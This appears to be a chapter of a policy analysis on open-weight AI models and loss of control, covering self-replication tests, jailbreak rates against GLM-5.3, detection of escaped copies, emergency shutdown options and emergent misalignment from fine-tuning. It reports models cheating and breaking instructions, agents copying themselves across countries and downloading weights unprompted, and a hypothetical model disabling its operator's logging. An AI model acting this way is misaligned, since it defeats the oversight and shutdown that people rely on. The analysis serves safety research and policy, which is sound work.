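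The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that wide access lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just used an open model to investigate the breach. The companies were concerned with the developer's control over its product, and their letter does not discuss models that resist their operators.

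One of its arguments does apply to loss of control. The companies wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The OpenAI breach supports the first claim, since it began inside the company, where outsiders could not have foreseen it. But the breach supports letting outsiders inspect closed models at least as strongly as it supports publishing their weights.

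The companies also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is hard to reconcile with NTIA's warning that the evidence may arrive only after release. The delay may be tolerable for many kinds of misuse. If criminals use an open model for fraud, the government can apply what it learns to later models, although some harm will occur in the meantime. But the first full demonstration of loss of control might be irreversible.

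### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, which depends on closed models. Days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

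Amodei's main worry was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, whether or not they published it. Amodei's second worry was that powerful models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks and "may have serious alignment problems". Unlike the letter's signatories, Amodei named both misuse and the model's own behaviour as risks. Amodei thought open models were potentially riskier on both counts, because developers have little ability to guard, monitor or withdraw them.

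Amodei argued against banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, writing that a ban would achieve nothing because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This argument applies better to misuse than to misalignment, because a misaligned agent can cause harm without a bad actor. A well-meaning bank or hospital could cause an accident by giving a poorly understood model broad permissions, and a ban would cover those users. The same accident could happen with a closed model, so this gap in Amodei's argument does not make a ban a good idea.

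Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. If the tests work, this avoids the delay that NTIA worried about, because a developer or regulator could find a problem before the weights are public. The tests would need to be more reliable for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot correct a mistaken judgement after publishing the weights, as it could with a hosted model.

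Amodei and the signatories also disagreed about whether openness favours defence. Amodei doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In his example from biology, a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population against it takes years. This argument is about misuse and does not apply directly to escaped agents, where the defenders' main problem might be finding and stopping many copies.

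Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* took a position close to Amodei's. It called a ban a terrible idea but argued that the companies' campaign went too far if it meant exempting open models from duties to reduce risk. It based those duties on the risks of ordinary use, so they are relevant to accidents as well as crime.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the debate as being about both existential risk and near-term misuse. It listed four dangers: the spread of bioweapons, cyber capability, censorship and the flow of sensitive data to Beijing. All four involve people or governments using a model rather than a model escaping control.

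### GLM-5.3 and the two kinds of evidence

Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, and by September 2026 worries about open models had become more concrete. On September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests, which found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, from finding a weakness to exploiting it. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier and had given it only to selected defenders so that they could fix software first.

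In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accepted that defenders benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Still, the five-month gap is within the range of independent estimates, and it shows how short a head start a restricted release gives.

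The evidence above concerns misuse, but the security company Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 behaves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. A model that breaks rules to reach a goal shows a little of the propensity that loss of control would require. Cheating on a test falls far short of escaping an operator, but the same published model had both strong hacking skills and a tendency to ignore limits.

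Z.ai had helped write the framework that leaves loss of control off its list of risks until substantial evidence shows that open release increases that risk. Irregular's result is not such evidence, because GLM-5.3 would presumably have cheated just as much on Z.ai's own servers. But the result makes the question of whether open release increases the risk more pressing, since Z.ai cannot correct the copies that others run.

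Speculation about more serious cases has started from people's misuse of open models. After the security company Mindgard removed the restrictions on an earlier Kimi model, the model set up an assistant with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale described a theoretical next step in which one such agent creates a swarm of self-improving agents. CBS News noted that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would not necessarily know if this happened, because the model is open. The swarm remains a conjecture, since the model in the test was following the direction its users had pushed it.

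### What export controls can reach

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export control rule that covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights are public. The rule therefore applied only to weights that developers could still protect, and not to published weights, which nobody can recall.

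The developer of a hosted model can still withdraw it after release, as a case from June 2026 shows. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. A similar letter to Moonshot could not stop people from using copies of Kimi K3 they had already downloaded.

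Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open models if governments apply them at the right points. One such point may be the supply of chips. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, arguing that Chinese companies cannot train more powerful models than American companies without them. Amodei also wants action against large-scale distillation, which partly offsets the chip shortage by reducing the computing power needed for training. Both measures would act before a model exists and could lengthen the gap and give people more time, but they would not restore anyone's control over weights that are already public.

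### China's draft rules and Moonshot's limit

China's government moved towards controls of its own in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, draft rules would ban the export of AI technology that generates or mutates malicious software, and would restrict tools that use AI to discover software weaknesses. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. These concerns are about misuse, and are similar to those NTIA assessed two years earlier. The rules' effect will depend heavily on whether publishing a model's weights counts as an export, because Chinese companies release most of the leading open models. Jie Tang, a founder of Z.ai, has argued for opening the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible.

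When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed cyber-related data from the model's training and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting weaknesses, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

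The measure is aimed at hackers, but it is also relevant to loss of control. An agent that is worse at breaking into computers has fewer ways to escape the one it runs on. The filtering does not address whether the agent would try to escape, and someone with the weights could train the missing skills back in, given suitable data and enough computing power.

Moonshot's limit is also a marginal test, and it has the same weakness as the invented example of ten releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better on the cyber test than its predecessor, so Moonshot made its downloadable models better at hacking while staying within its rule. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, as the phrase suggests, the limit also rises whenever a closed laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI builds a stronger model, even one available only to a few defenders. Moonshot could then publish weights that it would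 have held back the month before.

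## Whether copies of a model could be found and shut down

Moonshot's filtering and the tests Amodei proposed have to work before a model's weights are public. If they fail, someone has to find the running copies and shut them down. A model can end up beyond its developer's reach if the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies itself to other computers.

These routes differ in who controls the copies. Publication gives copies to many operators, most of whom have no reason to hide them and can shut them down. A thief can also shut down a stolen copy, but will try to keep it secret. A model that has copied itself may have no operator, so this route comes closest to loss of control in the strict sense.

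### What replication tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes results from RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. On 11 of its 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two closed models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

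The institute also reported the best score for each group of skills in the third quarter of 2025: 80 per cent for obtaining weights, 84 per cent for obtaining computing power, 46 per cent for setting up a copy on new computers, and 70 per cent for keeping access to those computers. A real escape would need all of these steps in a row, without anyone noticing. If one model had every top score and the steps were independent, it would complete the sequence about 22 per cent of the time. This figure is only a rough illustration, since the scores may come from different models and the tasks are simplified.

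The AI Security Institute judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real conditions, and it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. It added in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in reality or would try to. In *SOCK* (2025), another set of replication tests, models succeeded at a similar rate in a controlled setting, in 26 of 40 model-task pairings.

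Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence more recently in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Weights | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 13% |
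| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |

Some models often refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting these as failures would lower its success rate to 15 per cent. But refusals offer little protection in an open model, because whoever runs it can train it not to refuse.

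In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Canada. That copy set up another in the United States, which set up one in Finland, which set up one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help. The researchers then ended the chain.

The target computers were deliberately weak and had no extra defences, so these rates would be lower against well-protected systems. The agents were also following instructions, so the experiment measured their capability rather than their propensity to act this way on their own. The institute judged that real-world success was unlikely, but it based this on models that are now more than a year old.

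The closed models in this experiment could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of an open Qwen model instead. Some agents, most often those running Claude Opus 4.6, worked out that they could download these weights from Hugging Face and did so without anyone suggesting it. A published model's weights can be obtained this easily, while a closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer. Publication therefore makes self-replication easier, even if the open model is no more misaligned than a closed one.

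Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies, according to Air and colleagues. In 2026 Anthropic removed it from the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it can no longer delay a release. The timing is odd, given that Claude's success rate at self-replication rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, though the companies may be covering the same danger under other categories.

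### Finding the copies

Investigators would have to find a copy before anyone could shut it down. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about what investigators could learn from open sources, meaning information available without secret intelligence or a developer's cooperation. The paper lists 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave and rates how feasible and useful it would be to look for each.

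Transcripts of suspicious conversations that users post online scored high on both usefulness and feasibility. Unexpected connections or replication across computers, the most direct evidence that a model is spreading, scored high on usefulness but low on feasibility. That feasibility rating rises to high if regulators can see data that is not public.

Bollinger and colleagues put most confidence in the "inference chokepoint". Inference is the running of a trained model, and they argue that a small number of cloud providers handle it for the most capable models. An agent that relies on such a model must keep sending requests to one of those providers, and investigators could watch for this traffic. They call the chokepoint the most reliable structural detection point available and say that no privileged access is needed. The claim about access is doubtful, because they also write that the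 cloud providers are the ones who can see this traffic.

The chokepoint works best for an agent that uses a hosted model. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights sends no requests to a model provider, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines. They expect stolen weights to matter less as models do more of their reasoning while running, which takes a lot of computing power. A month after their paper came out, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, whose weights let anyone with enough hardware do similar reasoning without going through a model provider. Most such users would have to rent the hardware, so a cloud provider might still notice the load, but might not know what was causing it.

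No one has confirmed a real case of loss of control, so the paper's methods have not been tested on one. Bollinger and colleagues also accept that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

Investigators also need to agree on what would justify an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for this. It defines loss of control more loosely, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI. It warns that open models make detection harder because people can run and modify them with little oversight. It recommends, among other measures, mandatory incident reporting, regular exercises at AI companies, and better sharing of information about who has large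 amounts of computing power.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offer a scale that could supply such thresholds. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, they name seven warning signs:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of a system's operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
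- unauthorised resource acquisition;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did;
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use.

The scale then grades how often and how seriously these signs appear. The table gives the main criteria for each level.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
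| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across real uses, or two signs in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now, and the Hugging Face breach shows why it would be hard to choose one. The Institute for Security and Technology identified both goal misgeneralisation and unauthorised resource acquisition in the breach, and two signs in one system would suggest level 3. But the agents began in an internal evaluation, which belongs at level 1, and then reached another company's live servers.

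The scale also doesn't account for who is running the model. If a hosted model and a published one showed the same isolated fault in real use, both would be at level 2, although the developer could correct every copy of the hosted model and perhaps only a few copies of the published one.

### A hypothetical discovery after 30 days

An invented example shows how much this difference matters. A developer launches a capable model, and 30 days later a researcher discovers that, during long tasks, it sometimes switches off its operator's logging and continues work the operator has cancelled. Neither the developer nor its customers had noticed.

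**If the developer serves the model online,** it can patch or withdraw the model the same day. Withdrawing it stops every customer's agent, because each step an agent takes depends on the developer's computers. OpenAI has built a central halt system for its internal jobs. Some damage may remain, since ordinary programs that an agent set up earlier could keep running. Withdrawal could also disrupt customers enough to make the developer hesitate.

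**If the developer has published the weights,** it can only warn people and release a corrected version. Everyone who downloaded the model in those 30 days has to hear the warning, believe it and act. If 10,000 operators were running the model and 95 per cent stopped within a week, 500 would still be running it. Some might not know the warning applied to them, because they had downloaded a modified version under another name. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a safety test of the original provides little information about such versions, so the tendency could be stronger in some of them and absent from others. Cloud providers could contact or cut off customers who run the model, if they can recognise it.

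**If a thief has stolen the weights,** the developer can fix its own service but not the thief's copy. The thief may have a selfish reason to heed a public warning, since the thief could lose control of the model too. Outsiders can do little until they find the copy. If they find it, shutting it down may be easier than shutting down a published model, because a thief who wants an advantage over others has reason not to share the weights. Police might need to shut down only one data centre, provided it was in a country that would let them.

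In all three cases the operator can still turn off the computer, so nobody has yet lost control in the strict sense. That would change if a copy moved somewhere its operator didn't know about. No one who received a warning could then act on it. The hosted model would be the least likely to escape in this way, because it would first have to obtain its own weights.

### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

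RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government could do in a far worse case. It assumes that an AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and considers only measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. It describes the harm these measures would do to people and infrastructure but does not estimate their financial cost.

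| Option | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground | Highly uncertain, since buildings shield computers; about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Massive damage, especially to power grids, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Stopping the routing of internet traffic | Very difficult; needs control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | Severe disruption of essential services |
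| Shutting down the internet's address directory | More practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American; a capable AI could manage without the directory | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Impossible to do completely; hitting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key cables could disrupt most traffic | Severe disruption, with some regions possibly cut off |
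| Releasing other AI programs to take the rogue AI's computing power or delete it | Relatively promising but highly speculative | Less damage to infrastructure, but people might lose control of these programs too |

An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise that work without the internet. An electromagnetic pulse could even help the AI if it survived in shielded machines while people lost the power and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning with other countries more important.

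This pessimism applies to the extreme case. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better options if authorities could identify specific targets. So the outlook for stopping a few copies in known places is much better than the table suggests.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes such local measures in a graduated plan. The plan adopts the strict definition of loss of control used by the International AI Safety Report. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two works are not fully independent. Against an AI that actively resists people, responders would start with closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems. They could then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. As a last resort, they would cut off power and halt industrial production,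 accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, for accidents in which no system is resisting. Companies and governments could install these now with fairly little political difficulty.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it. If authorities restored the networks while copies survived, the AI could start spreading again. Identifying who or what was behind an attack emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A foreign government's agents and agents that nobody controls might behave alike at first but would call for very different responses.

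### Chips, electricity and money

The main argument against treating open weights as uncontrollable is that a model can't run without chips, electricity and someone to pay for them. Gruetzemacher bases containment on this dependence, naming data centres, networks and power supplies among the things an AI would need to operate worldwide. A cloud provider can switch off the machines a model runs on without understanding the model or having its latest version.

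This objection is strong for the largest models. A cluster big enough to run Kimi K3 uses a lot of power, generates large bills and usually belongs to a company that a government can contact, so providers could stop many of the copies in use.

Smaller models make it harder to shut down copies by closing accounts. In tests by Air and colleagues, the most successful open model, Qwen3.6-27B, was also the smallest by total parameters. It ran on a single chip and matched GPT-5.4. The 64 chips recommended for one copy of Kimi K3 could run 64 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each in a different place and under a different account, so a provider that closed one account would stop only one copy.

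Money may not be much of a barrier either. RepliBench's tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best models scored highest on the tasks that involved obtaining computing power. Agents might also break into computers that other people are paying for. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI under attack could leave dormant copies on scattered devices, which would use no computing power and attract no attention until a person or another program started them.

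Even so, scattered hardware limits what the copies can do. A dormant copy is harmless until it finds a machine that can run it. Every computer in the chain from Canada to India had a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which most ordinary servers and home computers lack. An agent would mostly find such chips in places whose owners could respond. Small models are also less capable overall than the best large ones, so a copy that is easy to hide may be easier to outwit.

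Cloud providers are therefore best placed to stop the most capable models soon after release, but will lose some of that power as smaller models improve. Smaller models are already getting better at copying themselves. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, while its successor, which has the same number of parameters and runs on the same single chip, succeeded in 4 of 31.

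## Fine-tuning experiments on closed and open models

Fine-tuning can make a copy of a model behave worse than the version its developer tested, which makes finding that copy more important. People can fine-tune a model through a developer's API or on weights they have downloaded. In 2025, outside researchers trained one of OpenAI's closed models on flawed computer code, and it began giving hostile answers about unrelated subjects. The same year, OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it.

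### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python coding, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. GPT-4o is a closed model, so the team trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that when the tuned model was asked about matters unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.

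The team also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither showed the effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Insecure code alone therefore did not seem to be enough to cause it, and it seemed to matter that the assistant had slipped in flaws the user hadn't asked for.

In the best-known result, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned. That figure comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers.

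### Results by model

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model the eight original questions 30 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | How they fine-tuned it | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
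| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's API | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's API | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open weights | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open weights | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The largest fall was in a closed model, so keeping the weights private does not prevent the effect if customers can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning the two Qwen models on secure code also lowered their scores, so part of their fall came from fine-tuning itself. The table cannot show which company's models are more susceptible, because the training methods differed.

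Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less common. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned both times. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to finish a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

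If larger models are more susceptible, the small models that are easiest to hide would be less worrying, but this pattern may be specific to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that produced emergent misalignment across many model sizes, including some that used bad advice instead of insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. OpenAI's API did not let them inspect GPT-4o partway through training, so they made each training step much smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. They conclude that careful training can avoid misalignment, though this only helps people who know to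 look for it.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, which caused more misalignment than insecure code did. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found that one pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", had grown stronger. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the tuned models reduced their misalignment.

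On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes it more likely to imitate the villains. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in open models to web pages about villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The format of the examples seems to matter as well as their content.

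Other researchers think instead that narrow training damages the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that it erodes the alignment the model had already learned. Costa and Vicente argue that it also makes the model worse at keeping characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer the same questions ten times. Once the models had been trained on insecure code, their answers moved towards the extremes and varied more between attempts.

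The effect may also be less stable than the early studies implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of the recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because each team has tested its explanation on different models and data.

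### Tuned models that pass standard tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found misalignment that rarely showed up in answers to the usual questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of those answers were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when they told the model to format its answers like Python code.

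Further training on harmless examples did not solve this. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 such examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when a question resembled the original training data. They also re-examined the control in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. It had looked safe because the original tests did not include questions that mentioned an educational purpose. When a question did mention one, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers.

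### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had often estimated the danger of a release by checking how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests the model as released, while a determined attacker would train it further. So before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, the researchers trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as such an attacker would.

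The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's best training methods, they made one version that almost never refused requests and two more that were as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

They compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

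| Area | What the tests measured | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Knowledge relevant to biological threats; finding errors in laboratory procedures | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Level or better, mostly by small margins |
| Cybersecurity | Hacking puzzles; attacks on simulated networks | Slightly worse on puzzles; both failed on every network without hints | Not compared |

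The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged that model to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after the extra training. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI also considered how much risk they would add beyond that of existing open models, and found that those models nearly matched the tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests.

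Wallace and colleagues probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because they did not give the other open models the same extra training. But the comparison could also understate it, since their training dataset was fairly small and better agent software might have improved the model's results.

OpenAI asked outside experts, including the evaluation organisation METR, to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine, while METR's own table lists eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published which test results would lead it to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to that rating. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its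 account before publication.

### What the gpt-oss study left out

The study did not test for loss of control. Its worst-case tests measured what gpt-oss could do for an attacker, not whether it would deceive the person running it, evade oversight or pursue goals of its own. The closest subject in OpenAI's safety policy is AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from the policy's High threshold and that a little more training would not change this. OpenAI did test the ordinary version on software engineering and on reproducing research papers, and it stayed below the threshold.

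The cybersecurity results are still indirectly relevant to loss of control. Most of the tuned model's failures came from general weaknesses as an agent: it managed time badly, had trouble using tools and stopped too soon. Those weaknesses would also have made it hard for the model to escape human control. But this is reassuring only about gpt-oss as of August 2025. A year later, Anthropic found that the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself.

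OpenAI knew enough to test for emergent misalignment too, but it did not. Miles Wang and Olivia Watkins worked on both the persona study and the worst-case study, which appeared two months apart. Schreiber and Goldstein later trained 12 models on insecure code, including the gpt-oss models, which did not become broadly misaligned. OpenAI therefore probably did not miss a large effect of that kind, but it could not have known this when it released the weights.

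OpenAI helped people keep control of gpt-oss by putting no direct pressure on the models' chain of thought during training, hoping that developers would be able to monitor it. Each person who runs a copy decides whether to do this monitoring.

### The provider's position

A model tuned through an API stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can intervene at every stage. The table compares this with downloaded weights.

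| Stage | Fine-tuning API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screen the customer's data and refuse the job | Nothing, since it never sees the data |
| During training | Limit settings such as the size of each training step | Nothing |
| Before use | Test the tuned model and hold it back | Nothing, and it may not know the model exists |
| During use | Monitor requests and answers | Nothing |
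| After a fault appears | Withdraw the tuned model | Publish a warning or a new version |

The experiments show that a provider cannot fully rely on screening the training data or testing the tuned model. Screening is difficult because the harmful part of the data may be small or look innocent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting deliberately disguised training data among the unsolved problems of fine-tuning APIs. Testing can also fail, since a tuned model may misbehave only in situations that resemble its training. But the provider can see the customer's data and could write test questions that imitate it.

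Withdrawing a model is the provider's most dependable power, because it works even if the provider doesn't understand what went wrong. Casper and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own training. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not withdraw the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

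Downloaded weights give a careful user better tools than an API does. That user can test a model at every stage of fine-tuning and stop before misalignment appears. Anyone with the weights can also look inside the model for warning signs such as the toxic persona. However, an API protects better against careless and malicious customers.

### Making open models resist modification

Since a developer cannot intervene after publishing the weights, any protection has to be part of the model itself. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the text a model first learns from. An attacker cannot bring back knowledge of biological weapons that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In one, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

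Filtering does not always work. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as they would have expected without the reduction. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it later, for example in a scientific paper.

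Filtering training data seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies, which is a more serious limit for loss of control. Casper and colleagues report that removing material about whole scientific fields produced lasting protection, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, did not. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of four models trained on different mixtures of text, including one with filtered data and one with extra material about alignment. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Filtering might therefore not stop later training from making an open model hostile.

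A second method is to train the finished model to resist modification. Its designers often report that their safeguards survive thousands of steps of harmful training, but in other researchers' tests, even the best fail after several hundred. Even surviving thousands of steps might offer little protection, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

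Developers can't undo the release of a model's weights, but they can also delay it. Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, present this as an example for other developers. A staged release gives people time to find faults, but it doesn't make the published weights any harder to modify.

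### What researchers still find missing

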